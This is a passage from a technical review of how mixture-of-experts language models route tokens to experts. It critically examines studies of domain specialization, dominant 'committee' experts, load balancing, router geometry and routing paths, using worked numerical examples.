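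A broad label can hide an expert that specializes in a narrow subject. Suppose an expert is active for every token about patents and for 12.5% of all other tokens. If tokens about patents make up 2% of a legal collection, the expert's frequency on the whole collection is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 12.5% = 14.3%. Its preference for legal text would be about 1.14, close to the value of 1 that indicates no preference. The tight cluster that Lasy and colleagues found is therefore evidence against experts that specialize in whole sources, but not against experts that specialize in narrow subjects. They acknowledge that the relevant domains might cut across the Pile's boundaries, or might be defined by syntax instead of topic.

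Finer labels would help, but it is unclear which ones to use. Herbst and colleagues consider it an open question what counts as a domain for a language model. They avoid hand-chosen labels by clustering related tokens, but the clusters describe single tokens and reveal little about a passage's topic.

*OpenMoE* and Chen and colleagues use translated texts, which keep the topic the same while the language changes. Separating topic from vocabulary is harder, because texts on different subjects use different words. One way is to compare only the tokens that both subjects share, such as "the", "of" and the comma, and check whether their routing differs. A difference would show that the router responds to the context as well as to the word. Comparing one word in two senses applies the same idea to a single token.

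A label can also make an expert sound more specialised than it is. Lasy and colleagues give the example of an expert that fires often on Spanish text. It would look like a Spanish expert in a study of languages, but in a broader sample Spanish would be only a small part of what it receives, alongside material that the language study left out.

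## Do a few experts dominate, and how does load balancing change the counts?

*The Illusion of Specialization* reports that questions about subjects as different as law and physics activate nearly the same experts. In each layer of three models, a small group of experts, which the paper calls a "Standing Committee", received much of the routing weight whatever the subject. The paper concludes that specialisation is far less common than people believe, and that load balancing may harm training by working against this concentration. However, the main measurements come from one token per question, which probably explains much of the overlap between subjects.

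### How an expert joins the committee

The study uses MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which the researchers group into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they average each expert's routing weight and rank the experts. They then choose the committee in three steps.

1. An expert is a candidate if it ranks among the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
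2. Each candidate gets a mean rank and a variance of rank across the domains. A domain where it misses the top *k* counts as rank *k* + 1.
3. A candidate joins the committee unless another one does at least as well on both measures and better on one. This is the Pareto rule.

The main text presents committees of two to five experts. Four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite receive the largest share of routing weight, 70.5%. The table gives each model's averages. Its third and last columns are calculated from *k* and the number of experts.

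| Model | Mean Jaccard overlap between domains | Top experts shared (approx.) | Mean Gini | Gini if the same *k* experts split all the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.874 | 7.5 of 8 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.867 | 5.6 of 6 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.867 | 7.4 of 8 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The overlap is far above chance, which for OLMoE would be one expert in eight. The other results add less than they seem to. The Gini coefficients are only slightly higher than they would be if the same *k* experts split the weight equally. Qwen3 selects one expert in 16 for each token and OLMoE one in eight, which is enough to produce the difference between their coefficients. The paper instead suggests, because Qwen3 has the highest Gini, that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 70.5% is only slightly above the 67% that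 four of its six selected experts would hold if all six had equal shares.

The committees are small partly because of the selection rule. With nine domains and *k* = 8, a layer's top sets have 72 places. Each candidate needs at least eight of them, so there can be at most nine candidates, whether the layer has 64 experts or 128. The Pareto rule then removes most of these. If a layer had eight candidates whose mean ranks and variances were unrelated, 2.7 would survive on average. The real committees average 1.7 members in OLMoE, 2.3 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 2.5 in Qwen3, and 21 of the 90 layers have a committee of one. In OLMoE's first layer, for example, expert 49 ranks first in every domain, so the Pareto rule excludes all the others, even any that rank in the top eight in every domain.

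Membership also depends on *k*. When OLMoE ran with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained, and with four, 17% remained. Some turnover is expected because changing *k* alters the hidden states that later routers receive, but this much is surprising if the committees are a fixed core.

### One token per question

By default, the study records routing only at the last token of each prompt, which matters if all the prompts end the same way. The paper and its appendices don't show the prompts. In the usual MMLU format, which *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reproduces, every prompt ends with "Answer:". If the study used this format, it measured routing at that colon every time, just before the model gave its answer letter.

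The effect on the overlap could be large. Suppose two subjects share two of eight experts on each of the first 99 tokens of a prompt and 7.5 on the last. The overlap is 7.5 at the last token but averages only about 2.1 over the whole prompt. The paper does not test this explanation, which is an inference from its method, but some of its figures fit. An appendix gives the proportion of experts "used" in each layer: 12% to 20% in OLMoE, 9% to 20% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% to 12% in Qwen3. The lowest values correspond to 8, 6 and 8 experts, which is exactly *k* in each model. In those layers, nearly every question in the benchmark seems to have ended on the same experts. That would be very surprising if the routing reflected the vocabulary of 57 subjects, but it is what we would expect if it was recorded at the same final colon in every prompt.

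The OLMoE paper also reports that the model used its experts fairly evenly on a broad sample of web pages. That could not be true if the same eight experts received nearly all the weight on every kind of token.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b. In the late layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading them. The routing diverged once the model began to answer. They suggest that the late hidden states already represent the opening words of the reply, which in this model are nearly the same for every prompt. Removing the chat template reduced the overlap. They also note that studies of expert committees rely on short inputs (under 100 tokens for MMLU) and that shared syntax may explain the committees.

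In a case study, *The Illusion of Specialization* finds that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, whereas technical terms were scattered over many experts. The paper infers that the committee handles reasoning and syntax, and that the remaining experts hold specialised knowledge. However, it counts a link between a token and an expert only if the link occurs in at least three domains. "The" occurs in all nine, but the name of a chemical rarely occurs in three, so technical terms could hardly meet this requirement even if each always went to the same expert.

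### Web text in ten languages

The researchers repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on C4, a collection of web pages, to check that the committees do not depend on multiple-choice questions. They took 100 samples in each of ten languages and sorted the languages into four groups: European, Asian, Middle Eastern, and one containing English and Russian. They cut off long samples at 512 tokens, so the final tokens should vary much more than in MMLU, although many pages probably end with a full stop.

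The 14 reported layers again have committees of one to four experts, which receive between 12% and 66% of the weight. With four groups, an expert meets the 80% rule only if it ranks in the top six for all of them. A layer would almost never contain such an expert if each group's top six were random, so some experts rank highly across very different languages.

Most of them do not rank highly on exam questions, though. Comparing the paper's two lists layer by layer shows that only eight of the 28 committee members on C4 were also members on MMLU, compared with about one expected by chance. In six of the 14 layers, the two committees share no members. The Pareto rule exaggerates the turnover, because an expert can miss the committee and still be among the six most heavily weighted. Even so, the group changes too much with the type of text to be the fixed backbone that the name suggests, although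 a few of its members may be.

### Masking the committee

The researchers also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on these experts. They suppressed the committee's routing weights in one layer at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and had the model answer MMLU questions. The table shows the three layers they chose as representative. The last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among those answered |
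|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% | 5% |

Across all 11 layers tested, masking reduced accuracy to between 3% and 19%, so these experts matter for this task. But a model that had only lost its knowledge and was guessing among four letters would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 5% is much too low for guessing. Many of the outputs marked wrong were probably not valid choices, which would mean that masking disrupted the model's ability to answer in the required form. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would show whether the damage is more general.

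The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random experts, or experts outside the committee that are selected equally often. The second comparison matters more because most random experts would not have been active for the token, so masking them would do little. In layer 26, where the committee has two members, the natural comparison is masking two of the other experts that usually process the same tokens. If that did as much damage, committee membership would add nothing to what selection already shows.

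### What balancing does to a count

Load balancing evens out the totals, so a flat chart of activation frequencies for pooled text is not evidence against specialisation. *Let's Scale Step by Step* found that balanced totals can coexist with clear preferences in each domain.

Uneven totals can be just as misleading, because load balancing applies to the training mixture, not the researcher's sample. Suppose the training text is 90% prose and 10% code, and an expert is active for 10% of prose tokens and 35% of code tokens. Its overall frequency is 12.5%, the same as OLMoE's baseline. In a test sample with equal amounts of prose and code, its frequency rises to 22.5%, and the expert looks dominant although the router has not changed.

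The penalty's effect on specialisation depends on which tokens it is computed over. Each training update processes a global batch, which may contain a thousand sequences, in micro-batches of a few sequences each. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training software computes the penalty separately for each micro-batch and then averages the results. A micro-batch often contains text from only one domain, so the penalty conflicts with specialisation, as it does with the small balancing groups in *ST-MoE*.

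Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* = 2, and its router sends all law tokens to experts 1 and 2 and all code tokens to experts 3 and 4, with equal probabilities. In a micro-batch of legal text, experts 1 and 2 process every token, so the penalty is 4, the same as if the whole model had collapsed onto two experts. If the penalty is computed over equal amounts of law and code, each expert receives half of the tokens and the penalty is 2, the value for perfectly even use. Balancing over micro-batches therefore penalises complete specialisation as heavily as routing collapse.

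Qiu and colleagues let the devices share their expert counts, so the penalty covers many more sequences. This requires sending only one number per expert and, with suitable settings, adds less than 3% to training time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Parameters, total / active | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
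|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B / 2.5B | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

With micro-batch balancing, most experts were active equally often on English literature. A few were slightly more active on code or mathematics, but none exceeded 15%. With global balancing, expert activation differed noticeably between domains, and many experts were active for more than 20% of mathematical tokens.

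A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on as many tokens as a micro-batch contains, drawn at random from the global batch. In one set of runs with the smallest model, perplexity was 8.17 with micro-batches and 8.04 with both the global batch and the random selection, so variety explains nearly all of the improvement.

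Falke and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their eight languages. When they balanced each sequence separately, weakening the penalty made experts purer but left more of them underused. Balancing over more sequences, up to 64, improved the trade-off. The number of sequences mattered much more than which of four balancing methods they used. The improvement depended on each device letting its experts accept enough tokens. Under tight limits, less specialised models performed best.

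The same factor may explain why domain patterns in the DeepSeek-V3 report were stronger with adjustable biases than with a penalty. Developers usually adjust the biases using the whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues applied both methods to 512 sequences, the perplexities were almost equal, at 8.08 for the biases and 8.04 for the penalty.

Batch size has a similar effect in expert-choice routing, where each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens in a batch instead of each token picking its experts. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) found that domain patterns became sharper as the batch grew from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* aims to balance the expected routing over all the data, because small batches give a biased estimate of it.

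The published version of *Demons in the Detail* reports that Qwen3's developers used global-batch balancing. Yet in the committee study, Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost the same mean overlap as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This similarity would be less surprising if the study mostly measured how the models process the end of a prompt.

### Why balancing makes a router ignore what tokens share

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of small batches. They write the hidden state of token *t* as

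*h*ₜ = μ + ξₜ

Here μ is a direction that all the tokens share, and ξₜ is what distinguishes token *t*. The differences ξₜ are independent and average out to zero. Instead of the usual penalty, they use a simpler one, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and perfectly even ones. They also assume that the scores are small, which makes the softmax approximately linear:

probability of expert *i* ≈ 1/*N* + (sᵢ − average score) / *N*

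When one averages this over all tokens, the differences cancel out and only the shared part remains:

average probability of expert *i* ≈ 1/*N* + (wᵢ · μ − average of wⱼ · μ over all experts) / *N*

The probabilities are even only if wᵢ · μ is the same for every expert. The shared direction then adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the ranking or the softmax, so the router selects experts only by how tokens differ from one another.

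For example, suppose μ is (4, 0) and two tokens differ from it by (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their hidden states are (4, 1) and (4, −1). With router vectors (1, 1) and (0, −1), expert 1 scores higher for both tokens, 5 to −1 and 3 to 1. If the second vector becomes (1, −1), the scores are 5 to 3 and 3 to 5, and each expert gets one token. The shared direction now adds the same amount, 4, to both experts' scores.

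In a batch of purely legal text, the features that mark the text as legal are part of μ, so balancing discourages the router from using them. In a mixed batch, the same features distinguish some tokens from others, and the router can use them freely. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, making informative directions hard for the router to find. They expect only partial suppression in real models, because training also rewards good predictions.

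The evidence comes from 16 web texts. In gpt-oss-20b, reportedly trained with a balancing penalty, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, the router's outputs do not follow this trend, and its vectors respond only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, trained without this penalty, shows no sign of suppressing that direction.

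That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), Muon instead of AdamW. Its hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, has the same architecture and shows the same contrast, but again both the penalty and the optimiser differ. A model trained with AdamW and no penalty would help separate the two causes.

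### Training experts to diverge

Global balancing permits domain specialisation, whereas the Expert Divergence Learning of Li and colleagues rewards it directly. For each training batch, the method averages the router's probabilities over the sequences in each labelled domain. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence for every pair of domains and adds this penalty:

average over all pairs of −log(JSD + ε)

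The small constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when a pair's divergence is zero. With natural logarithms, raising the divergence from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the pair's term by 0.69, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces the term by only 0.02. The pressure to separate domains is therefore greatest for pairs that the router treats almost identically.

This penalty can coexist with load balancing. Li and colleagues show that total variation in routing is the sum of the variation between domains and the variation within them. Load balancing encourages total variation, and the new penalty shifts more of it to variation between domains. In the four-expert example, sending law to one pair of experts and code to the other satisfies both, if load is balanced over a batch that mixes law and code.

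They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 40% were English, 40% Chinese and 20% mathematical. One version used these three sources as labels, and another used 49 labels: 24 English topics, 24 Chinese topics and mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Total parameters | Ordinary training | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
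| 8B | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15B | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The 49 labels gave the best average at every size, and the new penalty also lowered the language-modelling loss. Training the largest model became about 2% slower. In some layers, the domains activated more distinct sets of experts, and scrambling the router generally did more damage than in the ordinary model.

The benchmark gains are small, however. Half of the 15B model's improvement with 49 labels comes from one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where the score rose from 29.83% to 33.56%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 295 questions, so the difference is 11 questions, which could easily be chance. The MMLU score did not improve. The lower loss is better evidence that the method helps, since it does not depend on a few hundred questions.

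Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, also blame the balancing penalty for overlapping experts and overly uniform routing, but during post-training, the later stage that adapts a model to particular uses. Their remedy includes a penalty that encourages experts to differ, but unlike Li and colleagues, they don't use domain labels. Labels affect how to interpret the counts. If training rewarded the router for separating 49 named topics, a chart showing those topics separated confirms that the penalty worked, but not that the model would have divided its text that way without it.

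## What decides which experts a token reaches?

A trained router has fixed weights, so a token's hidden state determines which experts it reaches. Tokens with identical hidden states go to the same experts, whatever words or texts they come from, so if routing differs between languages, words or topics, the hidden states must differ too. Tokens with very different hidden states can still share an expert, because a router responds to only a small part of each hidden state.

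*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's first few layers select experts by applying a fixed formula, a hash function, to the token's ID number. In those layers, a token goes to the same experts regardless of context, so the arguments below do not apply.

### Similar hidden states receive similar scores

Let W be the router matrix, whose rows are the router vectors wᵢ, so that W*h* lists the scores of all *N* experts. For two tokens with hidden states *h* and *h′*, the scores differ by W(*h* − *h′*). This gives a simple bound:

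‖W*h* − W*h′*‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖*h* − *h′*‖

Bars around a vector denote its length, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If a model adds a constant bias to each expert's score, the bias cancels in the difference.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick refine this bound. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a router were very sensitive to a direction in which hidden states never differ, ‖W‖ would be large and the bound needlessly loose. They therefore use a projection Π that keeps only the *r* main directions of a sample of hidden states, and they add the rest separately:

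‖W*h* − W*h′*‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(*h* − *h′*)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(*h* − *h′*)‖

The router's scores for two hidden states can differ by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the states along the main directions, multiplied by the router's greatest sensitivity to those directions. The second is the contribution of the remaining directions. The proof splits *h* − *h′* into its components along the main and remaining directions, then applies the triangle inequality.

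A layer with two experts, *k* = 1 and hidden states of two numbers shows what the bound allows. If the router vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), ‖W‖ is about 1.41. Expert 1 then receives every token whose first number is positive, and expert 2 receives every token whose first number is negative, whatever the second number is.

| Two hidden states | Distance | Largest possible score difference | Actual score difference | Experts selected |
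|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 and 1 |
| (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, 1) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | 4 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1) and (2, −5) | 6 | 8.49 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The hidden states in the last row are the furthest apart, yet their scores are identical. Those in the second row are close together but lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the experts. *L2R* (2026) points out that linear routers divide the space of hidden states with flat boundaries like this one.

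Wang and colleagues checked the relationship in the middle layer of five models, using every pair of tokens from 16 web texts. They plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the scores, and the points formed a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, which the algebra guarantees. The wide end of the triangle is more informative, because it shows that pairs with very different hidden states could have either similar or different scores. (A few outliers involved the first token of a text, whose hidden state contains extreme values.)

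The bound is an upper limit on score differences, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the actual differences were far below it. The refinement lowered the bound only a little, because the trained router was already most sensitive to the main directions.

The same relationship holds for whole texts. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones, averaging the hidden states of each text. Texts with similar averages used similar experts in all five models. Pairs of one web and one mathematical text had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, which would explain why activation counts differ between domains.

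### When similar scores still lead to different experts

The abstract of the same paper calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. Strictly speaking, they are not necessary, as the wide end of the triangle shows, and they are not sufficient, because top-k selection turns a small difference in scores into a different choice when two experts are nearly tied.

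Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the router selects the same experts if every score changes by less than γ/2, where γ is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. For instance, if the eighth-ranked expert in OLMoE scores 1.30 and the ninth 1.26, changes of less than 0.02 cannot swap them, but they will swap if the eighth's score falls by 0.03 and the ninth's rises by 0.03.

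Such near-ties seem to be common among the lower-ranked experts. Wang and colleagues removed the minor directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, keeping 1,200 of 2,048 directions. The top-ranked expert in the tenth layer usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only be swaps in order among the selected experts.

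Even rounding errors can change which experts are selected. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), the software that generates text might send a token to experts 2 and 7, while the training software, using the same weights at a different numerical precision, sends it to experts 2 and 8. In a model that selects only one expert per token, a change like this replaces the token's entire routed computation. ZAYA1-8B is such a model, so its developers recorded the choices made during generation and replayed them in training (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, 2026). Anyone comparing activation logs should produce them with the same software and precision.

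### Why a shared expert does not prove a shared meaning

The router in an OLMoE layer turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores. At least 1,984 independent directions in the hidden state therefore have no effect on the scores, so two tokens can differ along all of them and still reach the same experts. Top-k selection then discards most of the differences between the scores.

Tokens can also share an expert for different reasons. Suppose one direction in the hidden state marks patents and another marks recipes. A router vector of (1, 1) along these directions gives a patent token (1, 0) and a recipe token (0, 1) the same score, so the expert receives both even though they share neither feature. A linear router can therefore easily produce the pattern that Lasy and colleagues propose, in which each expert handles several separate, narrow features.

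### How routers and hidden states come to match

The bound holds for any linear router, even one with random weights. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick) reports that an untrained router already spreads tokens over many experts if the tokens' hidden states are diverse. So the bound cannot explain why one expert receives patents and another recipes, which depends on what the router vectors have learned.

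Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain part of this routing by how training updates the weights. When a token reaches an expert, the gradients for the expert's router vector and for each of its neurons' input vectors are multiples of the token's hidden state. During training, these vectors therefore accumulate multiples of the same hidden states. A new token that resembles those the expert has processed should then get a high router score and a strong response from the neurons. The researchers found this correlation between score and response in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles.

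They also trained a model whose router had no learned weights. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, with the similarity scores adjusted by load-balancing biases. This router balanced the load better than the learned routers they compared it with, and the model's predictions were only modestly worse. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a summary of the tokens each expert has already received.

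The hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so every router score can be divided into contributions from these sources. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for four models. It measures a source's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts, because adding the same amount to every expert's score does not change the ranking.

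In OLMoE, the token's initial vector strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but its influence then fell rapidly. Attention's influence was also greatest in the early layers. In most later layers, the outputs of earlier experts had the largest effect. Removing one second-layer expert's contribution to later scores changed the ranking of the top experts in three much deeper layers far more than removing the contribution of any other expert in the second layer. Activation patterns in different layers are therefore not independent evidence, since one selection can alter many later ones.

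### The part of a hidden state that the router can read

Ye and colleagues use the router's linearity to separate what can affect a selection from what cannot. The scores depend on *h* only through its dot products with the router vectors w₁ to w_N. All the weighted sums of these vectors form the row space of W, which has at most *N* dimensions. Any hidden state can be split into a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it:

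*h* = *h*ᵣ + *h*ᵤ, where wᵢ · *h*ᵤ = 0 for every expert *i*

It follows that W*h* = W*h*ᵣ, so the scores depend only on the readable part *h*ᵣ. Ye and colleagues compute the split with a singular value decomposition of W, which gives perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space. If V is the matrix with these vectors as columns, then *h*ᵣ = VVᵀ*h*. In the example with two experts, the readable part of (2, −5) is (2, 0) and the unreadable part *h*ᵤ is (0, −5).

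The part the router can read has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. This part can still contain a direction that raises every expert's score equally and so does not affect the choice. Labzin and colleagues remove these shifts by subtracting the average router vector from every row of W. This did not change any selections in the four models they tested.

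Ye and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the top-ranked expert from one part of the hidden state. They used about two million tokens and six models.

| Part given to the probe | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 99% | about 35% |
| Unreadable | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy mainly confirms the algebra. The 67% is more surprising, because the unreadable part cannot influence the current choice. It still predicts that choice because the two parts are correlated, as they would be if the unreadable part identified a word and the readable part contained features typical of that word. A probe's accuracy therefore shows that a part contains information about the choice, but doesn't show that the information causes it.

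Ye and colleagues interpret the next-layer results as a hand-off, in which experts turn content the current router can't read into a signal the next router can. A simpler explanation is that the next router reads different directions, most of which the current one can't read. Since each layer adds to the hidden state without overwriting it, much of what the next router reads may already be present before the current layer's experts run. An accuracy of 35% is also more than the "almost no information" the paper describes, since a random guess among 128 experts would be right less than 1% of the time.

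The readable part also changed substantially between neighbouring layers, while the unreadable part stayed similar, with a cosine similarity that settled between 0.75 and 0.90. Ye and colleagues describe this as control that "rotates" and content that accumulates. Some of this contrast would appear even if the hidden state did not change. If two successive Qwen3 routers read unrelated sets of 128 directions in the 2,048-dimensional hidden state, the readable parts of a typical unchanged state would have a cosine similarity of about 128/2,048, or 0.06, and the unreadable parts about 0.94.

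Labzin and colleagues found that the rotation is partly regular. They rotated each layer's coordinates to align the readable parts of the same token as closely as possible across layers. In a version of OLMoE, a single linear rule for moving from one layer to the next then explained 49% of the variation in the next readable part, up from 5% before the alignment. Fitting a separate rule for each pair of layers raised this only to 55%. Successive routers therefore seem to follow partly the same process in different coordinates. However, sharing router weights across layers badly damaged the models, so the routers are not interchangeable.

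According to Ye and colleagues, the readable part contains much less information about language, token identity and position than the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that experts exclusive to one language are concentrated in the early and late layers.

The selected experts also process the readable part, although the paper's names for the two parts, "control" and "content", can suggest that it only selects experts. Ahrac and colleagues kept OLMoE's selections and routing weights fixed and removed the router vector's direction from the selected experts' inputs, one layer at a time. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did.

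### Why a path carries more information than one choice

Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, so knowing which one ranks first for a token gives at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about that token. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary can take up to 17.6 bits, and the same token can have several meanings, so each expert has to receive many different kinds of token.

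A token's routing across several layers can be much more specific than its routing in one layer. Suppose an expert receives words about exhibitions and weather, and an expert in the next layer receives words about exhibitions and chemicals. Both are polysemantic, but only the exhibition words reach both. With 32 options per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, so a path could carry up to 45 bits of information. Real paths carry less because the choices in different layers are correlated.

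Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much information the full routing record contains. Selecting four of 32 experts gives at most 15.1 bits per layer of gpt-oss-20b, or 363 bits over its 24 layers. The router does not use all combinations equally, so the measured entropies of the layers add up to only 206 bits. This sum is an upper limit because it repeatedly counts information that layers share.

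They then trained a small network to identify a token from its routing record alone, and it was right 63% of the time. A larger network, given the records of 32 consecutive tokens, identified 91% of the tokens, helped by the regularities of language. This seems to conflict with the claim by Ye and colleagues that routing bypasses surface features such as token identity. However, they looked at one layer at a time and found that these features return in the first and last layers. Weak traces in the middle layers could also add up across layers.

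### Colons, exhibitions and brand names

Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type annotation, introduced a list or explanation, or appeared in a time of day. They are all the same token, so the differences must have come from context.

The paths may reflect the kind of text as much as the colon's function, since the type annotations appear in code, the introductory colons in ordinary prose, and the times in schedules and server logs. Tracing introductory colons and times inside code comments would help distinguish the two, as would a numerical measure of how well the paths separate.

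The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They grouped tokens that followed the same path, meaning their top-ranked experts matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for exhibitions. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents, and a third contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish *grasa* (fat). Adidas, McDonald's and Lenovo, the last written in Chinese, also shared a path. These words look nothing alike, so at least some paths group tokens by meaning across languages.

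Ye and colleagues also tested whether this structure comes from the readable part. Exact paths exist only for the router's own choices, so they used clustering instead, which works for any vector. In each layer, they sorted the readable parts of the hidden states into 32 clusters, then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. They did the same with the unreadable parts and with whole hidden states. They took 100 groups of each kind, discarded those an automated scorer judged uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group.

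| Vectors used for clustering | Distinct tokens among ten examples |
|---|---|
| Readable part | 4.3 |
| Unreadable part | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |

Groups based on the unreadable part nearly always repeat a single token, while groups based on the readable part contain different tokens. Some of this variety may be superficial, because "Exhibition" and "exhibition" can count as different tokens. The readable part also has at most 32 dimensions, and reducing a hidden state of 2,880 numbers to any 32 directions would blur the differences between words. Repeating the test with 32 random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the router.

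The scorer passed at least 95% of the groups for each of the three kinds of vector, so discarding the uninterpretable ones probably changed these averages little. But a group that repeats one word also passes easily. The experiment therefore shows that the readable part yields more varied groups, but it doesn't show that they are more monosemantic, which is what the paper's abstract claims.

### How many tokens share a path?

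The paths in these experiments include only the top-ranked expert in each layer, so they cover nine of the 36 selections that gpt-oss-20b makes for a token in layers 8 to 16. The top choice is the most stable one, but the other selected experts also process the token. Including them would make exact matches much rarer.

Two tokens rarely take exactly the same path through the experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) recorded the top-ranked experts of 7.18 million tokens in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts. The tokens took 6.26 million distinct paths, an average of 1.15 tokens per path, so at least 74% of the tokens took a path that no other token took.

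A sample of 7.18 million tokens can use at most 7.18 million of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths. Gu and colleagues conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of those paths, but this would be true of any sample this size. The entropy of the observed paths was 22.2 bits, close to the maximum of 22.8 bits that the sample allows. The most frequent paths have recognisable themes, such as punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech, but they cannot represent the many paths that only one token took.

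Paths through nine layers repeat more often than paths through 24. Ye and colleagues mention thousands of coherent groups but don't give the share of tokens in them. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens each would cover 1% of the 10 million tokens. Small numerical errors are also more likely to change a longer path. If rounding changed the top-ranked expert for 1% of tokens in each layer, independently across layers, about 9% of nine-layer paths and 38% of 48-layer paths would change.

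Ye and colleagues conclude that the natural unit for interpreting these models is the path rather than the expert. But dividing tokens into more groups tends to make each group more coherent, whatever the method. A fairer test would compare paths with an equal number of groups formed another way, such as by clustering the hidden states of a single layer.

Such fine distinctions may not be necessary either. Gu and colleagues trained a model whose layers share router weights, identified its most frequent paths early in training and then restricted it to the top 500. It averaged 48.9% on benchmarks, compared with 48.7% when it could use any path.

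## What do activation shifts reveal when the input is changed?

Texts from two domains differ in vocabulary, grammar, length and layout, and any of these could explain a difference in expert counts. A controlled test narrows down the cause by changing one property of the input and keeping the rest fixed. An expert's activation shift is its activation frequency on the changed input minus its activation frequency on the original.

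The meaning of a shift also depends on its position in the text. For example, "The lawyer read the letter twice" can be changed to "The doctor read the letter twice". Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first "The" has the same hidden states in both sentences and must go to the same experts. A shift at "lawyer" and "doctor" may show only that the router responds differently to the two words. From "read" onwards the words match again, so any shift must come from the context. Averaging over the whole sentence mixes these three cases.

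### One word, two senses

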